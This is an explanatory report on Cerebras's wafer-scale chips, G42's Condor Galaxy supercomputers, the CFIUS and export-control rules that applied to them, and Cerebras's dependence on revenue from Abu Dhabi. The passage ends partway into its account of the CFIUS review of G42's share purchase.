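# G42, Cerebras and the Condor Galaxy supercomputers

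## The two companies and the US rules that applied to them

Cerebras Systems, of Sunnyvale, California, designs very large computer chips for artificial intelligence. G42, short for Group 42 Holding Ltd, is an AI and cloud-computing group in Abu Dhabi, United Arab Emirates (UAE). In July 2023 the two companies announced Condor Galaxy, a planned network of nine AI supercomputers, and G42 became Cerebras's main customer that year. In 2024 G42 agreed to buy $335 million of Cerebras's shares. That purchase went before the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments that reviews foreign investments for national security risks. Separate export rules covered shipments of Cerebras machines to the Gulf. Cerebras first filed for a stock market listing in September 2024 and completed it in May 2026.

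### Cerebras and the wafer-scale chip

Andrew Feldman and four colleagues from an earlier company, SeaMicro, founded Cerebras in 2015. Chip plants usually print many copies of a circuit on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, and then cut it into separate chips. Cerebras instead makes a single chip, the Wafer-Scale Engine (WSE), out of the whole wafer. The third generation, the WSE-3, measures 46,225 square millimetres and has 900,000 cores, the small units that do the arithmetic. The usual AI chip is a graphics processing unit (GPU). Nvidia's B200, a leading GPU, has about 1,600 square millimetres of silicon in two pieces, according to a comparison in Cerebras's prospectus (2026), the disclosure of business and risks that a company makes before selling shares to the public.

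Chip size matters for AI because a neural network runs as a long chain of simple calculations, each of which needs the results of earlier ones, so data constantly moves between memory and cores and from one core to another. Data travels only a short distance within a chip, but between chips it has to go through connectors and cables, which Cerebras's founders say is thousands of times slower. Engineers who train a large model on GPUs have to split it across hundreds or thousands of them, which then spend part of their time waiting for each other. SiliconANGLE (2024) explained that when the whole network fits on one WSE-3, no data has to pass between GPUs in different parts of a server rack.

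The WSE-3 carries 44 gigabytes of memory on the chip, and its cores can read that memory at 21 petabytes (21 million gigabytes) a second, fast enough to read all of it in about two millionths of a second. By Cerebras's figures, a B200 package has 1/2,625 of that memory bandwidth and would need over five thousandths of a second to read the same amount. A language model has to run through its weights, the numbers it learned in training, for each new piece of text it produces, so memory speed limits how fast it can answer. These are the seller's own peak figures, however, and the memory is small by the standards of large models. At two bytes a weight, 44 gigabytes holds about 22 billion weights. A model with hundreds of billions must keep most of them elsewhere or spread them over several wafers, which brings back some of the traffic between devices.

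Wafer-scale chips are hard to make, and nobody had sold one before Cerebras. Every wafer has microscopic flaws. A factory that cuts its wafers into separate chips can throw away the bad ones, but Cerebras had to route work around the flaws. It also had to supply power to a chip the size of a dinner plate, cool it, and mount it without cracking it. The company spent about $200 million on these last three problems, known as packaging, before it had a working product in July 2019. Its second-generation computer, the CS-2, holds one WSE-2 chip. The later CS-3 holds one WSE-3 in a cabinet that SiliconANGLE compared to a mini fridge, and customers can link up to 2,048 CS-3s into one cluster.

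Finding customers was the harder problem. The early ones were mostly government laboratories, supercomputing centres and drug companies such as GlaxoSmithKline and AstraZeneca. The founders write in the 2026 prospectus that in those years "our solutions struggled to find a home". In 2022 Cerebras had revenue of $24.6 million and a net loss of $177.7 million. It spent $21.7 million making its products and providing its services, which left less than $3 million to cover $155.4 million of research and development. The company cut staff in the third quarter of 2022 and again in the first quarter of 2023.

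None of Cerebras's 2022 revenue came from G42, but G42 was already a small shareholder. In November 2021, one of its affiliates had paid about $40 million for roughly 1 percent of Cerebras, in a funding round that valued the company at more than $4 billion. Its sales were low for that valuation, so Cerebras had good reason to welcome a buyer who wanted whole supercomputers.

### G42, China and Microsoft

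G42 is a commercial group founded in 2018. Its chairman and controlling shareholder is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, a member of Abu Dhabi's ruling family and the UAE's national security adviser. Its chief executive is Peng Xiao. The group owns data centres, a cloud business, a health company and a developer of AI models. Other shareholders in mid-2024 included Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi government investment company, and two American firms, Microsoft and the private equity house Silver Lake. Because Sheikh Tahnoon also directs the UAE's security policy, American officials can hardly assess what G42 might do with a technology without considering what the Emirati state might do with it.

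The more pressing worry in Washington was G42's links to China. G42 used equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. In 2020 it ran trials of a Covid-19 vaccine with the Chinese state-owned drug maker Sinopharm and worked with BGI, a Chinese genomics company, on a programme to collect the genetic data of the UAE's population. An investment fund associated with G42 held a stake of about $100 million in ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. G42 was also the sole registered shareholder of ToTok, an Emirati messaging app that Apple and Google removed from their stores in December 2019 after press reports alleged that it was used for surveillance.

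In January 2024 Mike Gallagher, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to the Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, about G42. In the *Letter to Secretary Raimondo on AI Firm Ties to PRC Military* (2024), he alleged that G42 had extensive business relationships with Chinese military companies, state-owned entities and intelligence services. He asked the department to consider adding G42 and its subsidiaries to the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that US companies need a licence to supply with controlled goods. The Washington Times (2024) reported that Gallagher also wrote that Peng Xiao had held leading positions at Pegasus, a subsidiary of the Emirati spyware maker DarkMatter, which he described as a corporate affiliate of G42. (This Pegasus is a company unrelated to the Israeli spyware of the same name.) He mainly feared that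 American hardware and software sold to G42 would be diverted to affiliates in China.

Gallagher based these charges on documents his committee had reviewed, and he asked for an inquiry. His letter is better evidence of how an influential member of Congress saw G42 than of what G42 had done. The Commerce Department did not put G42 on the list. G42 responded mainly by cutting ties with Chinese companies. It had already promised to phase out its Huawei equipment after press reports in November 2023 about US officials' concerns, and in February 2024 it announced that it had sold its investments in China. Gallagher said he was "glad to see G42 reduce its investment exposure to Chinese companies", in a statement that NBC Miami later quoted.

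Two months after that announcement, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board, and G42 agreed to run its AI services on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. The companies had worked out the deal's security terms in talks with the US government. They gave the US and UAE governments binding assurances about the safe use of the technology, and G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its operations. In July 2024, the Republican chairmen of two House committees, John Moolenaar and Michael McCaul, asked the Biden administration for a classified briefing because they doubted that the protections were strong enough, according to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party.

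Microsoft's terms covered only its own technology and did not clear G42 to invest in other American companies. Microsoft's deal had also sent money out of the United States, whereas a purchase of Cerebras shares would be an Emirati investment in an American company, which CFIUS reviews.

### How CFIUS reviews an investment

President Gerald Ford set up the committee in 1975 to study foreign investment. In 1988, after the Japanese company Fujitsu tried to buy Fairchild Semiconductor, Congress gave the president power to block foreign takeovers. In 2018 it extended the system to some investments well short of a takeover. The current rules are in section 721 of the Defense Production Act and in Treasury regulations issued under it. The Treasury Secretary chairs the committee. The other voting members are the heads of the Departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Commerce, Defense, State and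 Energy, the US Trade Representative and the director of the White House science office. The Director of National Intelligence takes part without a vote and assesses the threat that the investor poses.

CFIUS can review any deal that could give a foreign investor control of a US business. The regulations define control as the power to decide important matters for the company, such as whether to sell its main assets, close a plant or dismiss senior managers, whether or not the investor uses that power. No fixed percentage of votes defines control. A large minority of the votes can be enough if the other holdings are scattered, and so can board seats or special contractual rights. The rule does not cover a purely passive investor who holds 10 percent of the votes or less.

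Since the 2018 reform the committee can also review a stake that gives no control at all, if the company works with critical technologies, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. For a critical-technology company the size of the stake is then irrelevant. What brings the deal under review is any one of these rights:

- access to important technical information that is not public;
- a seat on the board, a place there as an observer, or the right to nominate someone to either;
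- a say in substantive decisions about the critical technology, other than by voting shares.

An ordinary shareholder's vote does not by itself bring a small stake under the 2018 rule. But votes count towards control, and a large enough block can bring a deal within the committee's jurisdiction on that basis. An investor who takes non-voting shares, with no board rights and no access to technical information, may therefore fall outside that jurisdiction altogether. This is not automatic, because a side contract could give the investor the influence that the shares lack. If the shares can convert into voting shares, the committee considers how soon that could happen and whether the investor can trigger it.

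Cerebras very probably counted as a critical-technology company. The legal definition covers many products on the Commerce Department's export control list, and Cerebras needed a licence from that department to sell its CS-2 computers in the UAE.

Most CFIUS filings are voluntary, but parties must file before closing certain investments in critical technology. They can submit a short declaration, which CFIUS assesses within 30 days, or a full submission called a voluntary notice. Even when filing is optional, the parties have good reason to do it, because CFIUS can open a case on its own initiative years after a deal has closed. Once it has cleared a deal, it can normally reopen the case only if the parties misled it or broke the conditions of the clearance.

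The review period for a full notice begins only when the committee accepts the notice as complete. The first review lasts up to 45 days. If concerns remain, an investigation of up to 45 days follows, which the committee can extend by 15 days in extraordinary circumstances. If the case then goes to the president, he has 15 days to decide. These limits add up to 120 days, but a case can take much longer because parties who run out of time may withdraw their notice and file it again, which restarts the process. More than half of the 286 notices in 2022 went to investigation.

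A CFIUS case can end in several ways. The committee may conclude that it has no jurisdiction over the deal, clear it without conditions, or clear it under a mitigation agreement, which might keep the investor away from certain technology or require a government-approved security officer. The parties may also abandon the deal. Only the president can prohibit a deal or order an investor to sell what it has already bought, as George H. W. Bush did in 1990 when he made a Chinese state company give up MAMCO, an American maker of aircraft parts. CFIUS keeps its cases confidential and does not publish reasons for individual decisions, so outsiders learn about a review mostly from the companies, which choose their words with investors in mind.

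### Export licences

Export licences belong to a separate system. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides which advanced technology may leave the country, where it may go and who may receive it. An exporter of a controlled chip needs the bureau's permission, regardless of who owns the exporter. Cerebras could have needed a licence to ship a computer to an Abu Dhabi customer that held none of its shares, whereas a sale of shares to G42 would not itself have been an export. Approval under one system therefore does not count as approval under the other. Constellation Research's *Cerebras Systems preps IPO* noted that Cerebras disclosed a licence to sell CS-2 systems in the UAE when it filed for its listing in 2024. The rules have since become easier for G42. In November 2025 the department authorised exports to it of advanced chips equivalent to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell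 processors, and since July 2026 eligible US companies have been able to ship certain AI chips to G42 without an individual licence, on specified conditions.

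## The Condor Galaxy supercomputers: what was announced and what was built

On 20 July 2023, G42 and Cerebras announced Condor Galaxy, a planned network of nine supercomputers that would together reach 36 exaFLOPs, or 36 billion billion arithmetic operations a second. The first machine, CG-1, was already open to users in Santa Clara, California. Cerebras (2023) planned to add CG-2 and CG-3 in the United States in early 2024 and six more machines later that year. *Cerebras to Enable 'Condor Galaxy' Network of AI Supercomputers* (Shilov, 2023) reports that those six would be in other parts of the world and that the whole network would cost over $900 million.

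At $900 million for nine machines, each would cost about $100 million. G42 signed a $100 million contract, which *AI Chip Challenger Gains Traction*, an item in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, describes as covering the first three machines. The sum fits CG-1 alone much better.

### CG-1 and its 4 exaFLOPs

CG-1 links 64 CS-2 systems with 850,000 cores each, for a total of 54.4 million. Cerebras rated it at 4 exaFLOPs. Nine machines of this design would contain 576 CS-2s and reach the advertised 36 exaFLOPs.

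The rating is for 16-bit arithmetic, which is less precise than the 64-bit arithmetic scientists use for simulations, but which chips can do much faster. Neural networks tolerate the lower precision. The TOP500, the usual ranking of scientific supercomputers, uses the speed a machine reaches while solving a large set of equations in 64-bit arithmetic, whereas Cerebras gave a theoretical peak. Frontier, the American government machine that led the ranking in mid-2023, scored about 1.2 exaFLOPs, but this lower figure does not mean it was slower than CG-1.

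The 4 exaFLOPs probably also include operations that the chips never carry out. Engineers can set many of a network's weights to zero, and a chip that recognises the zeros can skip those multiplications. Chip makers often count the skipped operations as if the chip had done them. In November 2022, Cerebras rated Andromeda, a machine with 16 CS-2s, at more than 1 exaFLOP of "AI compute" but 120 petaFLOPs (0.12 exaFLOPs) of dense 16-bit arithmetic, which excludes skipped operations. CG-1 has four times as many CS-2s, so its dense speed should be about 480 petaFLOPs, roughly an eighth of the 4 exaFLOPs that Shilov called "dense".

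### How 64 systems train one model

In its standard form CG-1 can train models with up to 600 billion weights. At two bytes each, these take up 1,200 gigabytes, thirty times the 40 gigabytes of memory on a WSE-2. Cerebras therefore keeps the weights outside the wafers, in a separate memory store, and streams them to the chips one layer of the network at a time. A training step goes like this:

1. The store sends out the weights of the first layer, and the network between the systems copies them to all 64.
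2. Each system applies those weights to its own share of the training text, keeps the results on the wafer, drops the weights and receives the next layer.
3. After the last layer the systems work backwards through the model and calculate how each weight should change to reduce the errors on their share of the text.
4. The network adds up the 64 sets of corrections on their way back, and the store updates the weights once.

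Engineers call this data parallelism, because every system runs the same model on different data. They don't have to split the model itself, as they do on GPUs. A program written for one CS-2 can run on 64 with little change. Cerebras also says CG-1's speed grows almost in proportion to the number of systems.

That is the seller's own measurement, and it measures how fast the machine processes text, which is not quite the same as how fast the model learns. With more systems, the machine usually processes more text per weight update. Beyond a certain amount, extra text per update improves the model less and less.

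The companies also planned to link the three American machines into one 12-exaFLOP computer with 192 CS-2s. Data would then have to travel between cities as well as between cabinets, and Shilov wrote that it was not yet clear how efficient such a network would be.

### CG-2, CG-3 and the six that were to follow

CG-2, the network's second phase, came in November 2023, according to Analytics India Magazine. It matched CG-1's 4 exaFLOPs and brought the total to 8. In March 2024 the companies announced CG-3, in Dallas, Texas. The original plan had put CG-2 in Austin, Texas, and CG-3 in Asheville, North Carolina. CG-3 was to have 64 of the new CS-3 systems. Each has a peak speed of 125 petaFLOPs, twice that of a CS-2 at the same price and power use, so CG-3 alone would reach 8 exaFLOPs.

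Cerebras (2024) put the network's "current total" at 16 exaFLOPs in that announcement, although it was only starting to build CG-3 and expected to open it in the second quarter of the year. The target had also grown, to more than 55 exaFLOPs by the end of 2024, according to Kowatek's *Cerebras breaks ground on Condor Galaxy 3*, a repost of a GamesBeat story. Reaching it would have required about five more machines of CG-3's size in nine months.

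Neither company appears to have announced the opening of a CG-4 or any later machine in the series. In May 2026, *Cerebras* (2026), from the promotional UAE Perspectives, still described Condor Galaxy as nine interconnected supercomputers worth $900 million, but those figures come from the 2023 plan and are poor evidence that anyone built the other six. The companies probably gave up the numbered series and put later equipment into other projects.

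They have not explained why. One possible reason is that the CS-3 reduced the number of machines needed, since 288 CS-3s have the same rated speed as the 576 CS-2s in the original plan. Another is that in October 2023, three months after the announcement, the US government tightened its licensing rules for shipping advanced chips to the UAE and many other countries, which made it harder to build abroad.

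Their later projects are mostly outside the United States. Semafor's *US chipmaker and key Abu Dhabi AI partner plots UAE expansion* (2025) reports that in October 2025 Cerebras wanted 40 megawatts of computing capacity in Abu Dhabi and hoped to install its hardware in the UAE-US AI Campus, a data centre site planned for 5 gigawatts. Those 40 megawatts are less than 1 percent of the site's planned capacity, but more power than Frontier uses. Cerebras then had 18 employees in the UAE and wanted 50 by the following year. By May 2026 it was installing equipment at Stargate UAE, part of the same campus, according to EnterpriseAM. In February 2026 G42 and Cerebras also announced an 8-exaFLOP supercomputer for India, which would match CG-3's computing capacity.

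### Who owned the machines and who used them

G42 bought the machines and Cerebras built them. Cerebras also ran CG-1, which was the first dedicated supercomputer it had operated for a partner. The machine was housed in a data centre belonging to a third company, Colovore. Both G42 and Cerebras offered time on CG-1 as a cloud service, so its users could include G42's own researchers and cloud customers as well as Cerebras's customers. The arrangement gave G42 a large amount of computing power in the United States, which it used remotely. In late 2024, according to Semafor, G42 had four times as much computing capacity there as in the UAE.

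### Jais and the other models

The best-known model trained on Condor Galaxy is Jais, which works in Arabic and English. Inception, a G42 company, released it in August 2023 with Cerebras and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi. The first version had 13 billion parameters.

Its developers were short of Arabic text. They collected 72 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of Arabic, against 279 billion of English and computer code. They trained the model on the Arabic about 1.6 times and on the rest once, for a total of 395 billion tokens. They included English partly because a model can use in one language what it has learned in another.

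Training the first Jais was a small job for a machine of CG-1's size. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, so Jais needed about 3 × 10²² operations. CG-1 would do that in about two hours at its headline speed, or about 18 hours at the dense speed estimated above. The developers used only 16 of the 64 systems for the final run, which raises the 18 hours to three days, and real training runs take longer because they always fall well short of peak speed.

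In its developers' own tests, Jais answered Arabic questions testing knowledge and reasoning much better than other open models did, and it came close to English models of similar size. But many of the Arabic questions were translated from English tests, so they measured general schooling and common sense better than knowledge of the Arab world.

A version with 30 billion weights followed in November 2023. Cerebras, which helped make both versions, called them "the best bilingual Arabic models in the world". In August 2024 the developers released a family of Jais models with up to 70 billion weights. They made the largest by giving Meta's Llama 2 further training in Arabic. Jais 2, from December 2025, also goes up to 70 billion weights, but its developers trained it from scratch.

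Condor Galaxy also produced BTLM-3B-8K, a small English model, and Crystal-Coder-7B, which writes code as well as text. Med42, a medical model, took only a weekend to train on CG-1 because its developers, too, started from Llama 2 and only had to add training on medical material. Semafor reported that G42 later used the network for parts of K2 Think, a 2025 reasoning model.

### Export rules for machines in the United States and in the UAE

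CG-1, CG-2 and CG-3 were in the United States, so Cerebras exported no chips when it set them up for G42. G42's engineers in Abu Dhabi could send data to the machines and retrieve the results. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not regard cloud computing as an export, and still did not in January 2026, according to CM Trade Law's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). G42 could therefore use chips in California that Cerebras would have needed a licence to ship to it.

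Cerebras said that it operated CG-1 under US law, which would ensure that adversary states did not use it. An operator can see which customers have accounts and can shut them out. But this left the vetting to a private company that depended on G42's business, whereas an export licence would have let the government set conditions in advance.

Systems shipped to the UAE did need a licence. The rules of October 2023 required one to export certain advanced chips, including components of Cerebras's products, to a group of countries that then included the UAE. By May 2026 Cerebras had licences to export the CS-2, the CS-3 and the future CS-4 to G42 and MBZUAI. Cerebras wrote in its prospectus that these licences require both seller and customer to take "rigorous" measures against diversion and misuse of the technology. If either breaks the conditions, BIS can revoke the licence, possibly after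 Cerebras has built the machines.

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, but in May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. In July 2026 a senior Commerce official told Congress that the government no longer planned to replace it, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026).

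In the same month, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), a rule in the Federal Register, exempted G42 and its subsidiary Core42 from licensing. The exemption holds only if the recipient and all end users are on an approved list. For G42 and Core42 it expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS decides otherwise, and BIS wrote that they will have to apply again if they have not become US companies by then. BIS did not explain in the rule how G42, an Abu Dhabi group with a royal chairman, would become a US company.

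The list of exempt entities does not name MBZUAI. Emirati government agencies are also exempt, but state-owned corporations and the agencies' grantees are not, so it is unclear whether MBZUAI, as a university, qualifies. If it does not, Cerebras still needs its licence to supply MBZUAI.

### Proposals to control remote access

None of this affects G42's use of the machines in the United States, but a bill in Congress could. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. The bill would give BIS authority over remote access to controlled technology, including equipment in the United States (Latham & Watkins, 2026). It then went to the Senate Banking Committee and was still a bill in late June, when the advocacy group FDD Action endorsed it (*H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act*, 2026).

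Passing the bill would not by itself cut G42 off. BIS would still have to decide which users and countries need a licence, and the bill's supporters mainly have China in mind. Cerebras nevertheless told investors that it was watching the bill because it could affect access to its computers.

Two milder proposals would have cloud companies monitor their customers. A rule that BIS proposed in January 2024 would require American providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report some who train large models. Cerebras was still tracking that proposal in May 2026. The Cloud Security Act, which two members of Congress introduced in June 2026, would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (IANS, 2026).

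In November 2026 the government did restrict one kind of remote access. BIS (2026) said its new rule was meant to stop customers from using data centres in third countries to get around export restrictions. The rule took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence for advanced chips that go into data centres providing "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China, Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Radar Digital's *US restricts remote access to AI chips and data centers* (2026) reported that operators must check who their customers are and who owns them, and that those already serving such companies have 90 days to get authorisation.

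This rule is not aimed at an Emirati company that trains a model on CG-3 from Abu Dhabi, because the UAE is not under a US arms embargo. The rule matters more for G42's data centres in the Gulf. If G42 wanted to rent out a large amount of computing power there to a Chinese company, it would still need a licence despite being on the July list, because that list does not override restrictions based on how a buyer uses the chips.

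## How much of Cerebras's revenue came from Abu Dhabi

Condor Galaxy increased Cerebras's sales within months. Cerebras reported revenue of $78.7 million for 2023 in *Business*, a chapter of its 2024 prospectus. Only $8.7 million of that came in the first half of the year, before the companies announced the project. G42 accounted for $65.1 million of the 2023 total, according to *كيف حول الاستثمار الإماراتي شركة خاسرة إلى جوهرة تكنولوجية في أمريكا؟* (2026), an Arabic article in the Dubai newspaper Al Bayan. Sacra's *Cerebras Revenue Concentrated in G42* gives G42's figure for the first half of 2024, and Cerebras's 2026 prospectus gives the percentages for 2024 and 2025.

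| Period | Total revenue | From G42 | From everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $24.6m | none | $24.6m |
| 2023 | $78.7m | $65.1m (83%) | $13.6m |
| First half of 2024 | $136.4m | $119.1m (87%) | $17.3m |
| All of 2024 | $290.3m | $246.7m (85%) | $43.5m |
| 2025 | $510.0m | $122.4m (24%) | $387.6m, including $316.2m (62%) from MBZUAI |

Cerebras's revenue tripled in 2023, but its sales to everyone except G42 fell by almost half. Investors noticed its dependence on G42 when it first filed for a listing in 2024. Matt Turck's *Quick S-1 Teardown* compared Cerebras with C3, a software company whose two largest customers made up 26 percent of revenue when it went public. Turck had thought that figure was high, but G42 alone made up 87 percent of Cerebras's revenue.

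### From G42 to MBZUAI

G42's share of Cerebras's revenue fell from 85 percent in 2024 to 24 percent in 2025, but MBZUAI, the AI university in Abu Dhabi, accounted for another 62 percent in 2025. Together they made up 86 percent, about the same as G42 alone the year before. MBZUAI's share in 2024 could have been at most 15 percent.

The switch from G42 to MBZUAI as Cerebras's largest customer happened early in 2025. Cerebras's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its report for the first quarter of 2026, identifies its two largest customers only as A and B. Customer A accounted for 78 percent of the money owed to Cerebras at the end of 2025, which matches MBZUAI's share in the prospectus. Customer B is a related party of A, so it is almost certainly G42. If these identifications are right, G42 brought in 64 percent of revenue in the first quarter of 2025 and MBZUAI 24 percent. Over the rest of the year, MBZUAI's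 share was about 71 percent.

Cerebras describes G42 and MBZUAI as "related parties", a term from US accounting rules for cases in which one organisation can control or significantly influence the other, or a third party has that kind of influence over both. The label does not make the university part of G42, but it means investors should not count them as two independent sources of demand. They also share a government, and a change in US policy towards the UAE could stop sales to both. MBZUAI may be more exposed than G42, because the export exemption of July 2026 names G42 and leaves the university's position unclear.

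Cerebras's breakdown of revenue by region can understate this dependence because it is based on customers' billing addresses. In the first quarter of 2025, the two Abu Dhabi customers accounted for about $88 million of revenue, but Cerebras recorded only $24.6 million for Europe, the Middle East and Africa combined. It must have billed most of the remaining $63 million in the United States, where G42 had its machines.

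The money customers owed Cerebras was just as concentrated as its revenue. G42 owed 91.0 percent of it at the end of 2024, and MBZUAI owed 77.9 percent a year later. But all customers together owed only $50 million at the end of 2025, while Cerebras held $354 million in customer deposits for work it had yet to do, so a default would have hurt it much less than a halt in new orders.

### The 2024 contracts

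G42 and MBZUAI made most of their large commitments within six months. Al Bayan, which drew on Cerebras's filings, gives this sequence for 2024:

- In April, G42 agreed to place orders for at least $300 million of computing products and services.
- In May, it paid Cerebras $300 million in advance.
- Also in May, it agreed to buy about $1.43 billion of systems and installation services, or to arrange for others to buy them.
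- In July, it placed an order for $178.7 million of systems, installation and support.
- In September, MBZUAI agreed to buy $350 million of systems, which counted towards the $1.43 billion.

The Next Platform's *Cerebras Needs Wall Street To Expand Beyond One Core Customer*, also based on the 2024 filing, gives the same $1.43 billion figure but a deadline of February 2025, while Al Bayan gives the end of 2025.

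The advance payment mattered because Cerebras has no chip factories. It pays outside companies to make its wafers and components, normally before it can deliver a computer and get paid. A large order can therefore drain a small company's cash even if the order is profitable. G42's $300 million covered payments to those suppliers for G42's own machines.

Cerebras recorded the money as a customer deposit, which is a debt. Argaam explained that Cerebras had to use it to fill G42's orders, or return it if G42 placed none. Cerebras received the cash at once but could count it as revenue only as it delivered the orders. The Next Platform found that $37 million had gone towards orders and that the other $263 million was still in restricted cash, which a company may use only for agreed purposes.

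Customer prepayments gave Cerebras a large inflow of cash while it was making heavy losses. It lost $66.6 million in the first half of 2024, but its operations brought in $311 million, including the $300 million customer deposit. For all of 2024, operations brought in $452 million, despite an operating loss of $101 million. The inflow reversed as Cerebras filled the prepaid orders. In the first quarter of 2025, customer deposits fell by $160 million and operations used $55 million. Over all of 2025, operations used $10 million, although revenue grew by 76 percent.

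### How much of the $1.43 billion turned into sales

Probably no more than half of G42's $1.43 billion commitment had become revenue for Cerebras by the later of the two reported deadlines. According to its accounts, Cerebras's revenue from all customers in 2024 and 2025 was $800 million, so at least $630 million of the commitment had not become revenue by the end of 2025. G42 and MBZUAI accounted for about $685 million of the $800 million, not counting whatever MBZUAI bought in 2024. Some of that $685 million was for machines that G42 had ordered before it made the commitment.

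Revenue can lag behind deliveries, especially for services that Cerebras provides over several years, so Cerebras may have delivered more of the hardware than the revenue indicates. Some of the remaining orders may be included in the $24.6 billion of contracted future revenue that Cerebras had at the end of 2025. Even so, the headline figure was a poor guide to what Cerebras would earn in the period.

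### Rescue or dependence

Jacob Helberg, a senior Trump administration official who works on economic diplomacy, cited Cerebras when he told members of Congress why Emirati investment mattered. Al Bayan reported in August 2026 that he said the Emiratis had all but brought the company back from the dead, and that it was now one of the jewels of American technology.

The figures mostly support his claim. Cerebras's operations used $164 million in cash in 2022, nearly seven times its revenue that year, and its other sales then shrank. Quartr's *Registration filing* puts Cerebras's cash at $90.9 million in mid-2024. That would have lasted about eight months at the rate the company was then losing money, though it may also have had securities to sell. Without G42, Cerebras would have had to find another large buyer, raise money on worse terms or cut its research.

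"Investment" is a loose description of this money, though, because G42 had put about $40 million into Cerebras's shares in 2021, while its purchases and deposit came to several times that. The purchases also fell far short of covering Cerebras's costs. In 2023, the company kept about a third of its revenue after paying to make its products. At that margin, G42's $65 million in purchases left about $22 million for other expenses, and Cerebras lost $127 million that year. The cash G42 paid in advance probably helped Cerebras more than the profit on the sales did.

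The same figures also support the view that the company's survival depended on one foreign buyer. In *Risk Factors*, a chapter of the 2024 prospectus, Cerebras warned investors that it depended on one customer. Tom's Hardware's *Cerebras files for IPO* later called its growth "fragile" because two customers still provided 86 percent of revenue in 2025. Other customers bought about $71 million worth that year, while Cerebras spent $345 million on research, sales and administration. Without Abu Dhabi, it would have had less revenue than in 2023 and much higher costs.

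The two views are compatible, since a company rescued by one customer depends on that customer. Cerebras later became able to survive longer without Abu Dhabi, mainly because it had more cash. Its sales to customers elsewhere grew from $13.6 million in 2023 to $71 million in 2025, still far too little to replace G42 and MBZUAI. But it had $1.7 billion in unrestricted cash at the end of March 2026, and its listing in May brought in another $6.2 billion. An Emirati withdrawal would still have cost Cerebras most of its current sales, but it could have paid its bills for years.

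### OpenAI, Amazon and the 2026 results

In December 2025, OpenAI became the first customer to buy from Cerebras on a larger scale than G42. It agreed to buy 750 megawatts of computing capacity for running AI models, which Cerebras is to install in stages from 2026 to 2028. Cerebras (2026) valued the deal at more than $20 billion, about 40 times its 2025 revenue. OpenAI may also buy another 1.25 gigawatts by the end of 2030.

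OpenAI also paid early, lending Cerebras about $1.0 billion at 6 percent interest in January 2026 to expand its data centres and manufacturing. Cerebras can repay the loan in computing capacity, in which case OpenAI waives the interest. OpenAI received a warrant for up to 33.4 million non-voting shares at almost no cost, but it gets all of them only if it buys the full 2 gigawatts.

OpenAI can end some or all of the agreement if Cerebras misses delivery dates, and Cerebras may then have to repay the loan at once. The contract also stops Cerebras from selling certain products to some of OpenAI's competitors, which makes it harder for Cerebras to find other large customers.

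Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, is one such customer. In March 2026 it signed a term sheet to put Cerebras machines in its own data centres, starting with a lease of several years. AWS can also earn a warrant for 2.7 million non-voting shares at $100 each, mainly by buying far more than the first lease covers. Cerebras wrote in its May prospectus that the two companies still had to negotiate the full agreement. Webull reported from Cerebras's August results call that the company expects its first revenue from the large cloud companies only in mid-2027.

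The new contracts had barely changed the customer mix by early 2026. First-quarter revenue was $193.4 million, with MBZUAI accounting for 63 percent and G42 for 11 percent, if they are customers A and B. Their combined share had fallen to 74 percent from 88 percent a year earlier, but their purchases had risen from about $88 million to $143 million. OpenAI brought in $16.9 million, less than 9 percent of revenue.

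The balance has probably shifted since then. Abu Dhabi has mostly bought hardware, whereas OpenAI pays for capacity that Cerebras runs for it, which counts as cloud revenue. Cerebras (2026) announced in August that its cloud business had nearly quadrupled in the second quarter from a year earlier. In the third quarter, cloud and other services brought in $141.9 million of the $210.8 million total, while hardware sales fell to $68.9 million from $96.8 million a year earlier, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cerebras Systems CBRS Q3 2026* (2026).

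As a rough estimate, G42 and MBZUAI accounted for a little under half of Cerebras's third-quarter revenue. This assumes that they bought all of the hardware and $33 million of services. They must have bought at least that much in services in the first quarter, because their purchases exceeded Cerebras's entire hardware revenue by $33 million. Their third-quarter share could be higher if their use of cloud services has grown, or lower if other customers bought some of the hardware.

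Cerebras is also signing smaller customers. Webull reported six deals of more than $30 million in the second quarter, and *Surging AI chip revenue and Microsoft deal boost Cerebras Systems stock* (Wheatley, 2026) linked a 17 percent rise in the share price in November partly to an agreement with Microsoft, which also owns part of G42. But most of Cerebras's contracted revenue is from OpenAI. At the end of March 2026, Cerebras had $25.0 billion under contract still to earn, and the OpenAI deal was worth more than $20 billion when the companies signed it. Cerebras expected to earn about $4 billion of that $25.0 billion by March 2028. That is about $2 billion a year, more than four times what G42 and MBZUAI spent in 2025. If Cerebras delivers on time, it will again depend heavily on one customer, this time an American company.

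## The CFIUS review of G42's share purchase and how it ended

In May 2024, G42 promised to buy $1.43 billion of systems and services from Cerebras and also agreed to buy part of the company. One of G42's affiliates was to pay $335 million for 22,851,296 new preferred shares, or $14.66 each. This was well below the roughly $27.74 a share that investors in the 2021 funding round, including G42, had paid. Either side could cancel if the purchase had not closed by 15 April 2025.

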